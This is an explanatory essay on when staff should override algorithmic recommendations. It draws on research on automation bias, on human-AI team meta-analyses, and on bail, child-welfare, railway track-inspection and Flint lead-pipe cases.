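Most agencies that adopt a remote system keep their staff and let them overrule it. This improves decisions only if staff overrule it in the right cases. A farmer who rejected one planting date in ten at random would do harm, however well they knew the soil, because most of the rejected dates would have been good.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides it into errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they act on a wrong recommendation. A farmer who follows a message to sow on Thursday even though the soil is wet makes an error of commission. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a system after seeing it make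 mistakes. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found more automation bias when tasks were complex or time was short, and less when people had to answer for their decisions.

### Giving advice the same weight every time

Someone can rely on a system about as much as they should on average and still rely on it in the wrong cases. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people blend their own estimate with the system's in nearly fixed proportions, whether or not they know something it lacks. If w is the weight a person puts on their own estimate:

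final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × system's estimate

Suppose the planting service estimates how many days a field needs to dry before sowing, and the farmer gives the two estimates equal weight, so that w is 0.5.

| Days until the field is fit to sow | Ordinary field | Field with a collapsed drain |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 14 |
| Service's estimate | 4 | 4 |
| Farmer's own estimate | 1 | 13 |
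| Equal weighting | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Error from equal weighting | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The farmer should have accepted the service's estimate for the ordinary field, having no special knowledge of it, and ignored the estimate for the other field, having seen the standing water there. Equal weighting moves the farmer too far from the service's estimate on the ordinary field and not far enough on the field with standing water.

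If nine fields in ten are ordinary, the farmer's average error is 1.9 + 1.8w days, where w is the weight they give their own estimate. Equal weighting gives an average error of 2.8 days. Following the service every time gives 1.9 days, the lowest possible with any fixed weight. A farmer who followed the service on the ordinary fields and their own estimate on the field with the drain would be wrong by one day on average.

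Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea online by asking participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended towards a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which facts the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though its workings stayed hidden. A farmer likewise needs to know whether the service has drainage records to tell whether its estimate already allows for the drain. A third experiment reduced error by 34% by steering participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm.

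A service could get a similar effect by changing its question. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use, instead of asking for their own forecast. In the example, the farmer would answer zero for the ordinary field and nine for the field with the drain. The service would add those days to its estimate without using the farmer's poor guess about ordinary drying times. The paper proves, for simple models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. The method is a form of asking, since the system makes the final estimate.

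People may also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who imperfectly combines private information with an AI's recommendation. It covers correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. For example, a farmer who thinks a field is dry because of its crust may feel surer after the service reports the same thing, although the satellite has only measured the same crust.

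### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

If people overrode AI systems only when they should, a person working with a system would do at least as well as either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

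People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the model was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the model 69%. In classifying birds, the model was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model.

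In these two tasks, the person judged the same review or picture as the model, so the results are better evidence about people's skill than about the value of unrecorded facts. But they do show that people given the final say don't necessarily use it well.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI, which includes today's language models, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the figures. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the extracted figures may contain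 errors.

In the 2026 data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but it is consistent with the case for asking people on site for information. A farmer who reports on the drain while the service works out the date is dividing the task with the service rather than second-guessing its answer.

### What to tell the person who takes over

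In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested what a system should tell people when it defers a case to them, using photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such photographs contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. A group of machine-learning models sorted the photographs, and the system used a cut-off on their combined score to choose about 1% to pass to people. The researchers estimated that this would reduce the human work from about 302 hours a month to three at most.

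Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 photographs that the model had deferred. With each photograph, participants saw either no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's guess, or both. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note. The researchers think the note may have made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate. Averaged over the conditions, accuracy was lower with the guess (57.8%) than without it (60.2%).

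Compared with no message, a wrong guess on its own lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while a right one raised it by 5.1. Right guesses had a smaller effect because most people already agreed with the model when it was right. On these figures, showing the guess would improve overall accuracy only if it were right more than about 63% of the time. The researchers had picked the photographs so that half the guesses were wrong, but even across all the deferred photographs the model was right only 58% of the time.

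In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2025) found that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it is confident and to give uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's prediction. People made too little use of the AI, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. However, showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. This study and the one by Bondi and colleagues disagree on whether to show people the prediction, but neither found much benefit from doing so. Bondi and colleagues also warn that their result may not hold for other tasks or for experts.

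The constant-weighting experiments give a further reason for caution when a farmer has local knowledge, because a farmer who sees the service's estimate may average it with their own. The service could tell the farmer that it is leaving the date to them, list the facts it considered, and show its estimate only after the farmer has answered.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Laboratory participants have little at stake and seldom know more than the model, whereas child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have experience and information of their own. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to investigate. Since August 2016 the county has given these workers a risk score from 1 to 20. A statistical model trained on past referrals calculates the score from government records. If the score for a child's predicted risk of being placed outside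 the home reaches 18, the case becomes a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

A technical fault gave some cases the wrong score, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of real entries. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong marks and fewer than 34% of the correct ones, which shows that they could tell the two apart to some extent, though far from perfectly.

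The workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The results of the visits supported their choices: more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in the same range. Workers showed no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

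Staff had not ignored the tool. They investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory mark after it was introduced, up from 58% before. Some of that rise may come from the approval rule and not from trust in the score. A worker who had ignored the tool and relied on the call and the records would still have produced much of the pattern above without noticing a mistake.

The workers also had an easier task than the farmer, because they could still look up the missing facts in the county's own data system and had learnt to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether people who started after the tool was introduced would do as well. They also note that the tool showed only a score. If it had displayed its inputs, workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

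### Judging an override when the other outcome is unknown

Analysts in Allegheny could compare each override with the recalculated scores. Usually, analysts have only the result of the chosen option, as with the farmer who rejects advice to sow. If a bail judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have come back to court.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoid this problem in a study of bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges receive two risk scores from a fixed points formula based on facts such as age and past convictions. The formula also recommends release or detention, but judges can override it. By law, their only concern at this stage is whether the defendant will commit misconduct, meaning missing a court date or being arrested again.

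Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair, since a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate:

effect of overriding = judge's misconduct rate − formula's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and 16% of those released commit misconduct. The researchers would set the formula's cut-off so that it also releases 80%. They would then need the misconduct rate for everyone below that cut-off, but judges detained some of those people.

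The missing figure can be estimated because defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar people below the cut-off. In a hypothetical example, judges who release 70% of this group see misconduct among 11% of those they release, judges who release 80% see 12%, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending the line to a judge who released everyone gives 14%, which is the rate the formula would have had. The first judge's overrides therefore raised misconduct by two percentage points. Counting only people who were actually released would have made the formula look better than it was, because judges had already detained some of the riskier defendants.

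Using random assignment, the researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the formula and 10% did better. If they had instead assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share doing worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

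These estimates depend on extending the line correctly, though Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several ways of drawing it. They also depend on judges pursuing only the aim the law allows. A judge who detained people for some other reason would appear bad at prediction, just as a farmer who refused Thursday for family reasons would appear to misjudge the soil. The results changed little when the researchers looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and different groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that other aims explain them.

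A farm service could not copy the method directly, because farmers do not get their fields at random. It could instead rotate agronomists between districts, or pay some of the farmers who reject a recommended sowing date to sow a small test strip on that date anyway. The strip would show what the advice would have produced.

Another solution is to use outcomes recorded by somebody else. A child-protection agency learns most about the families it visits, so its files are a poor guide to harm in other families. In the Colorado trial described in the previous section, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated. Staff could see the risk score only for randomly chosen families, so the comparison measures the effect of giving staff a score they are free to disregard, but not whether each departure from it was right.

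Access to the score reduced injury admissions and also lowered a broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations, though the latter result was barely statistically significant. Children whose families had been assigned a score were also about 60% less likely to be among the worst-affected 1%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. The study had no comparison group in which the algorithm decided alone, for legal and practical reasons.

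### What good overriders have in common

In nearly every case, the staff in Colorado had information that the scoring model lacked. The model, a form of logistic regression trained with machine learning on about 500,000 past records, based its score mostly on a family's history with the agency. It did not use the new allegation, because the text of incoming calls never reached the servers that ran it. Each team heard the allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. The teams also knew which kinds of information the model used, knowledge that helped participants in the demand experiment too.

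Staff with access to the score did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that staff considered how much good a visit would do as well as how much danger a child was in. A family with a long history might have a high score but nothing new to investigate. The benefits were concentrated in the more complex cases, including those where staff had expressed uncertainty.

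The bail judges also knew things the formula did not use, and most of them did worse because of it. Angelova and colleagues found that judges who overrode the formula well and those who did so badly treated the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode about equally often. They had similar years of experience, although the better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used the remaining information. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the others put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

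The weaker judges also gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. This part of the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the broken-leg argument that a reason for overriding should be a fact known to bear on the outcome.

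Feedback might have corrected some of these habits, but bail judges get feedback mostly on one kind of mistake. A crime by a released defendant can make the news, but no one finds out that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Laboratory participants usually get no feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 review in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten of them. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice.

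In studies with feedback, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in studies without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure differs clearly from zero. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers, with a loss when people had no feedback (g = −0.31) and an uncertain gain when they did (g = 0.30). Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn when to trust an explanation. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible.

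People need time to find the fact that justifies an override. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each family, but about five people shared the work, and the score summarised a history they would otherwise have had to piece together. Grimon and Mills think this let the teams focus more on the new allegation.

Polish employment offices had neither the time nor the incentive. From 2014 they used fixed scoring rules to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. A counsellor entered the answers to a set of questions and had the right to change the computer's result. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, counsellors did so in fewer than one case in 100. The reasons included lack of time, fear of repercussions from superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. A low override rate doesn't prove automation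 bias, because staff should rarely override a system that is rarely wrong. These reasons, however, would have discouraged counsellors from correcting the system even when it was wrong. (Australia removed the right altogether in aged care, as a later section describes.)

A recommendation can also change which mistakes staff get blamed for. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright argues that judges may have felt safer releasing someone when they could point to the recommendation if things went wrong. The same protection makes overriding riskier, because a judge who departs from the recommendation takes the blame alone.

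Public pressure does not seem to improve overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual habits. Misconduct rates hardly changed. Accountability can reduce automation bias in the laboratory, but here it appears to have made judges more cautious without making them more accurate.

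Requiring staff to explain an override need not have this effect. The Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval to close mandatory cases and still closed a third of them. A second opinion on the facts is different from a penalty for disagreeing, though staff may not see the difference if supervisors almost always refuse.

### When a person's skill changes

The people an agency identifies as its best overriders may not stay the best. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% later the same morning. A deferral rule based on their average accuracy would send them too few cases in the early morning and too many later.

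Mou and colleagues trained a machine-learning system to estimate how reliable a person is at each moment, using the time and whether that person's recent answers were right. They tested it on image recognition with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people. The system raised combined accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points compared with a method that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, although the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

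Most of the improvement came from learning the usual daily pattern. Removing all feedback on recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.4 percentage points. Feedback became more useful when a simulated expert departed from the pattern, because the system had no other sign of the change. An agency could therefore start with a simple rule, such as sending fewer difficult cases to staff at the end of a shift.

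A form of the missing-outcome problem also arises here, because the system can check a person's accuracy only on cases it passes to them. Mou and colleagues therefore suggest occasionally passing a case to a tired expert to find out whether they have recovered.

Another obstacle is that one person may make only a few overrides that can be scored. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) train a single model on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a handful of past decisions. However, their experts were artificial. Each was always right about some kinds of image and always wrong about the others, a pattern much easier to learn than a bail judge's.

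Keeping such records could make staff less willing to override. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use the records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only to decide which cases to pass on. A counsellor who expected every failed override to count against them in a performance review would have good reason to accept whatever the computer recommended.

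## Inspection records from railways and water pipes

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County could catch wrong scores because they could look up the same families in the county's own records. Maintenance crews can often check a remote system more directly, by opening the machine, walking the track or digging up the pipe. Their work also leaves records of what each inspection method found, though these records are easy to misread.

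In *Talking About Machines* (1996), Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox, describes how the company's technicians repaired photocopiers. The manuals Xerox gave them worked as fixed decision trees, in which an error code led to a test, and the result led to another test or to a part to replace. This suited faults that the manual's writers had foreseen. When the codes did not match what the copier was doing, technicians questioned the people who used it and swapped stories about similar machines until they could explain the symptoms. Part of what they needed to know was how an office used its copier and what its staff meant when they described a fault.

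Orr's technicians could put much of their knowledge into words, unlike Polanyi's cyclist, who cannot explain how to balance. They told stories that included the circumstances a decision tree leaves out. Xerox later built Eureka, a database where technicians submitted repair tips for colleagues to check and use, so a company can record some of this knowledge if it asks the right people. Orr did not measure how often the technicians' judgement was better than the manual's instructions. Railway inspection records include counts of what people and machines find.

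### What automated track inspection measures

Federal rules require American railroads to send an inspector over most of the busy main track twice a week, on foot or in a slow vehicle. Murphy (2026) cites an earlier investigation which found that track faults caused over a quarter of rail accidents on or next to main lines.

An automated geometry system uses lasers and other sensors on a moving railcar or locomotive to measure gauge (the distance between the rails), alignment (whether they deviate sideways), profile (whether they dip or rise) and warp (how quickly the height difference between the two rails changes along the track). It compares these measurements with fixed limits in the federal standards, so finding a defect does not require machine learning. Because the vehicle's weight presses on the track, the system can also detect movement that is invisible when the track is empty.

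Track geometry measurement systems do not inspect the parts that hold the rails in place. A wooden tie can be rotten, a fastener missing or the ballast (the stone bed under the track) clogged with mud while the rails are still within their limits. Some of these faults eventually affect the measurements, for example when weak ties let the rails spread under a train. A washout, where water carries away the ground beneath the track, can happen hours after a reading that shows no problem. The Federal Railroad Administration's proposed rule *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (October 2024) says the technology finds small changes quickly and accurately but is no substitute for visual inspection.

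This limit applies to geometry systems, not to every machine. BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, also has a camera system. Murphy reports that it photographed 165,000 miles of track in a year and found 1,900 defects. Cameras could in principle detect a missing fastener, but the regulator's 2025 decision to allow fewer visual inspections depends on geometry systems alone.

### A written rule for returning work to inspectors

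In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month on track that a geometry system tested monthly. On 5 December the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted a narrower five-year waiver, open to any railroad. Railroads that use it may cut visual inspections to once a week, but must test all main track and sidings in the chosen territory with a geometry system at least once a month.

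A trained reviewer checks the readings, and every fault the system reports counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds it is an error. Someone must then measure each defect on the ground. Federal standards sort track into classes, each with its own speed limit and tolerances. Track with an ordinary geometry defect meets only the standard for the next class down, while track with a severe one, called a multiclass drop, falls two or more classes. On track where freight trains may run at 60 miles an hour, a one-class drop lowers the limit to 40 and a two-class drop to 25. The railroad must protect trains, for instance by slowing them down, at once if the defect is severe and within 24 hours otherwise.

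The railroad divides its territory into groups of lines and calculates two rates for each group by the Saturday after a test:

defects per 100 miles = 100 × geometry defects found ÷ miles tested

If the rate for all geometry defects exceeds 2.0, or the rate for severe ones exceeds 0.1, visual inspections in that group return to twice a week from the next inspection week. They continue at that frequency until both rates are back within the limits.

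This rule for handing work back to people has several strengths. The regulator fixed the limits in advance and set a deadline of days, so a manager under pressure to save money cannot decide to wait. The railroads had asked to be allowed to miss the targets for two consecutive months before returning to normal inspections, but the regulator refused because that left too much risk of derailment. The rule also assigns the work to qualified inspectors who already visit the line every week.

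It is less certain that those inspectors would have time, because none of the conditions requires a railroad to keep enough of them to resume twice-weekly visits. A railroad that cut its inspection staff after two good years could have to hand work back to inspectors when it no longer had enough of them to do it.

A larger gap is that the trigger counts only geometry defects. If ties were rotting but the rails remained in position, inspectors might report 50 bad ties a week while both rates stayed at zero, and the railroad could continue with weekly visits. A stricter limit would not help, as with the two fields with identical readings.

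The regulator does receive information that could fill the gap, because railroads' monthly reports must include defects found by people, but these defects don't affect the automatic trigger. The regulator can also pause a waiver even if the railroad has met every condition, for example after derailments caused by track faults or when its own inspectors' reports differ greatly from the railroad's. It can use that power for rotten ties, but someone has to notice the problem and decide to act, whereas the geometry limits work automatically.

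Averaging defects across a group of lines weakens the trigger further. Suppose a group has 1,000 miles of track, with 10 geometry defects on one 100-mile line and nine on the other 900 miles. The group's rate is 1.9 per 100 miles, below the limit of 2, so the bad line keeps its reduced inspections even though its own rate is five times the limit. According to BMWED, the track workers' union, BNSF divided about 23,900 miles of track into only two territories, while Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles into ten groups. Very small groups can make the trigger too sensitive. One severe defect in 400 tested miles gives a rate of 0.25 per 100 miles and sends the whole group back to twice-weekly inspection.

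A railroad can also lower its defect rate by testing more often. If a 500-mile line develops 20 new geometry defects a month, one monthly test finds all 20, a rate of 4.0 per 100 tested miles. Four weekly tests, with repairs after each, find the same 20 over 2,000 tested miles, a rate of 1.0, although the track deteriorates just as fast. This incentive is mostly useful because the railroad repairs each fault sooner, but a lower rate does not prove that the track is in better condition. The waiver does forbid railroads from lowering the rate by reducing the speed limit along a whole line just before a test and restoring it afterwards without doing any maintenance.

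### Sixteen defects to one

The waiver took effect on parts of Union Pacific on 29 March 2026 and on BNSF's southern territory on 5 April. CSX and BNSF's northern territory were due to follow in July. From then, according to BMWED, the waiver would cover nearly a third of the largest railroads' track miles. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours automated inspection, reports that Norfolk Southern joined in August.

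The union compiled these counts from the railroads' filings. The rows marked "baseline" cover the period before the waiver began.

| Records | Found by people | Geometry defects among them | Found by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF, baseline | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, baseline | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | – | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month | about 610 | – | 90 |

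Whether people or machines find more track defects depends on which defects are counted. On BNSF South, people found more than 16 defects for every one the machines found, which BMWED treats as evidence that automated inspection cannot replace people. But the two counts mostly cover different faults. Inspectors record bad ties and loose joints, which the geometry system does not look for, and only about 2% of the defects people found in BNSF's baseline records concerned geometry. The machines found 4.6 times as many geometry defects as people did on BNSF, and about twice as many on Union Pacific.

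Under the waiver, inspectors also cover a line at least four times a month, while a geometry system may cover it only once. In its reply to the railroads, BMWED (2026) says that BNSF reported more than 1,000 untested miles in the first month and Union Pacific more than 100. Counting defects also gives a minor fault the same weight as one that could derail a train, and may include the same unrepaired fault several times.

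One comparison supports the union even on track geometry. In BNSF's baseline records, people found at least 42 severe geometry defects, while the machines found 10. Inspectors' more frequent visits could explain the gap, and they may classify faults differently from the system. The comparison still suggests that people sometimes find dangerous geometry faults before the next automated run, which matters when a railroad proposes to send inspectors half as often.

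BMWED also says that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and that only people can detect the other 74%. If, as BMWED's own figures indicate, about 98% of the defects that BNSF's inspectors found had nothing to do with geometry, the 74% must describe a different set of records. BNSF's cameras also cast doubt on the claim that only people can detect that 74%.

Machines found 90 defects on Union Pacific's 2,200 miles. If they tested each mile only once, the rate would be about 4 per 100 miles, twice the limit. The railroad may have tested much of the track more than once, some of the defects may not count towards the limit, or some groups may have returned to twice-weekly inspection. We can't tell which from the union's counts because they don't include the miles tested.

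### What fewer visits cost

The railroads' best evidence compares people and machines only on how many track geometry defects they find. Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* quotes BNSF's figures from an earlier request. The railroad's inspectors found 4,796 geometry defects over 39.2 million miles, while its geometry cars found 64,657 over 97% fewer miles, or roughly 450 times as many per mile.

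More testing also seems to leave track in better condition. In testimony to North Dakota legislators, McBeth (2021) reported that BNSF raised its automated testing in the state from 9,380 miles to 23,212, while defects fell from 12.33 to 2.32 per 100 miles. Extra testing alone can lower such a rate, as the 500-mile example showed. But the figures imply that the total number of defects also fell, from about 1,157 to 539, even though BNSF tested more miles. Maintenance that improved for other reasons could have contributed to the fall. *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* (Leffler) reports that the railroad association claims reductions in geometry defects of 90% in some cases.

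All this is a good reason to run geometry systems more often. It is a much weaker reason to cut visual inspections, because railroads can run more tests without a waiver. Unions made this point when the regulator approved the waiver, as FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks* reports. The proper comparison is between monthly testing with one visual inspection a week and monthly testing with two a week.

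According to the Gazette, the railroads answer that safety improved in BNSF and Norfolk Southern tests even when visual inspections fell to twice a month. The Federal Railroad Administration is more cautious. It says in its decision letter that the earlier test programmes showed potential benefits, but that several railroads never went below the required number of visual inspections, so their results could not show whether doing so was safe. It wants to collect the missing data under the new waiver.

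Fewer visits may have benefits of their own. Track inspectors sometimes get hurt, and those in BNSF's first pilot had more time for trouble spots such as switches, according to Trains. These gains have to outweigh the extra time that other faults go unnoticed. With evenly spaced visits twice a week, a fault that appears at a random moment waits an average of 1.75 days for the next inspector. With weekly visits it waits 3.5 days. If each inspector has only a 50% chance of noticing the fault, the average wait rises from 5.25 days to 10.5. In general:

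average wait = days between visits × (1/p − 1/2)

Here p is the chance that an inspector notices the fault on a given visit. Dropping a visit therefore does the most harm when faults are hard to see and quickly become dangerous. Waiting another five days is probably safe for a slowly rotting tie but is dangerous for a washout. Monthly reports would be more useful if they estimated how long each type of fault had been there and stated how urgently it needed repair.

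### Derailments and the Secure Tracks Act

Derailments matter most, but the evidence on them so far cannot show whether the waiver is safe. Progressive Railroading's *BNSF continues to make significant strides with safety* (2026) reports that the railroad's equipment incidents fell by 12% in the year to mid-June compared with the same months of 2025. That figure covers the whole company, most of which was not under the new waiver, and incidents had already fallen by 13% the year before.

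Four trains derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect there on 2 August. The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the railroad says it had kept all its visual inspections in the region and added automated ones. If so, the number of derailments there, high or low, is not evidence for or against weekly inspection.

Small changes in how often rare events happen are also hard to detect. Suppose a territory normally has 20 derailments a year from track faults. Chance alone would usually produce between 12 and 29, so a 25% increase, to 25, would look normal. The regulator plans to decide after the first year whether railroads can cut visual inspections further, so it will have to rely mainly on defect records. That makes the gap in the trigger more serious.

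Congress has considered settling the matter by law. In March, Senators Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *Secure Tracks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which the Senate referred to committee. In May, Representative Dina Titus (2026) proposed similar language as an amendment to the House transportation bill. Her amendment would require two visual inspections a week on main lines built for medium speeds or higher. It would also forbid a waiver unless the alternative method detects every kind of defect that the regulator recognises.

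The second provision would close the gap in the trigger, but it is very blunt. No geometry system could pass, nor could a camera system that missed small changes in gauge. Visual inspection might fail the same test, because people found so few geometry defects per mile. A combination of methods could cover every type of defect with fewer visits, but the wording is unclear on whether a railroad could count the combination as one alternative.

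Roll Call's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* (2026) reports that the committee adopted the amendment by 35 votes to 31, although both parties' leaders on the committee opposed it. The full House never debated or voted on the bill. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, wrote in November that the House was unlikely to do so before the new Congress, though the Democrat expected to lead the committee wanted to use the bill as a starting point for negotiations. Obando (2026), in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*, reported that Congress also had until 11 December to extend existing transport programmes. An extension could have included rail safety measures, but Ogozalek and Marquette (2026), in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, reported that a Senate committee chair was leaning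 against that in July. In early December the waiver was still in force and the Secure Tracks Act had not become law.

### Lead pipes in Flint

In Flint, Michigan, the remote system was better than the people who replaced it. After lead contaminated the city's drinking water, Flint had to find and replace the lead and galvanised steel service lines that connect homes to the water main. The city's records of these buried pipes, kept partly on handwritten index cards, were incomplete and often wrong. Digging at every home would have found them all, but each dig at a home with copper pipes used time and money that could have gone to a home with lead.

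*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a machine-learning model that estimated the chance of a hazardous pipe at each address from the old records and facts such as the home's age, value and location. Crews were asked to dig where the estimate was high and report what they found, and the researchers used the results to update the model.

*How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Madrigal, 2019) gives the results for two years. The hit rate is the share of excavated homes where crews found a pipe that needed replacing.

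| Year | How the city chose homes | Homes excavated | Pipes to replace | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mainly by the model's predictions | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
| 2018, to mid-December | By area and block, without the model | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |

The change came when the city hired AECOM, a national engineering firm, to manage the work, and AECOM stopped using the model's predictions. Mayor Karen Weaver, under pressure from residents, also told the firm to work in every part of the city and to dig at every home on the blocks it selected. Residents had complained when crews replaced a neighbour's pipe but not theirs. Officials had also insisted that the water was safe when it was not, so residents had good reason to distrust an assurance that their pipes were probably copper.

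Some of the fall in the hit rate would have happened anyway, because the crews had already removed many of the easiest pipes to find. Nearly 11,000 lead pipes had been replaced by the time Michigan reported to a federal court in July 2025 that the programme was complete. At most about 4,800 of them could have remained at the start of 2018, so even with perfect predictions, the hit rate for the 10,531 digs could not have been above roughly 45%. But with perfect predictions, the crews would have found all the remaining pipes in fewer than half as many digs. They actually found about a third of them, and the families with the other pipes lived with lead for longer.

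In 2019, a revised legal settlement between Flint and residents' groups required the city to use the model's predictions again when choosing where to dig. Some residents had gone to court to bring the model back, so there were local people on both sides of the dispute.

Weaver's order reflected a view about fairness rather than better knowledge of the pipes. A mayor is entitled to take such a view, and the hit rate does not measure fairness. Digging along a whole street treats neighbours alike and gives every family there a definite answer, but it meant that families elsewhere who probably had lead pipes had to wait. The model could have estimated how many homes with lead each approach would leave until the following year, and with those numbers city officials could have made the choice openly.

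### Who can observe the missing fact

A track inspector can see a rotten tie that does not appear in the geometry data. Nobody in Flint, including the mayor and the engineers, could see most of a buried pipe before digging. A resident might be able to inspect the pipe where it enters the basement, but that does not reveal what lies under the street. Being on site therefore gave the inspector an advantage over the remote system that the mayor did not have. An agency deciding whether to defer should ask what the people on site can observe about the particular case.

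The railway waiver has an automatic trigger for returning decisions to people on site, but the trigger is based on an incomplete measure. Flint had a much more complete measure, because every dig showed what that home's pipe was made of, but no rule required anyone to act on it. Crews were digging at about 200 homes a week in 2018, so a hit rate of 15% would have been obvious within a few weeks. A contract could have required AECOM to compare each week's finds with the number the model predicted for the most likely remaining homes, and to justify continuing if the finds fell far short.

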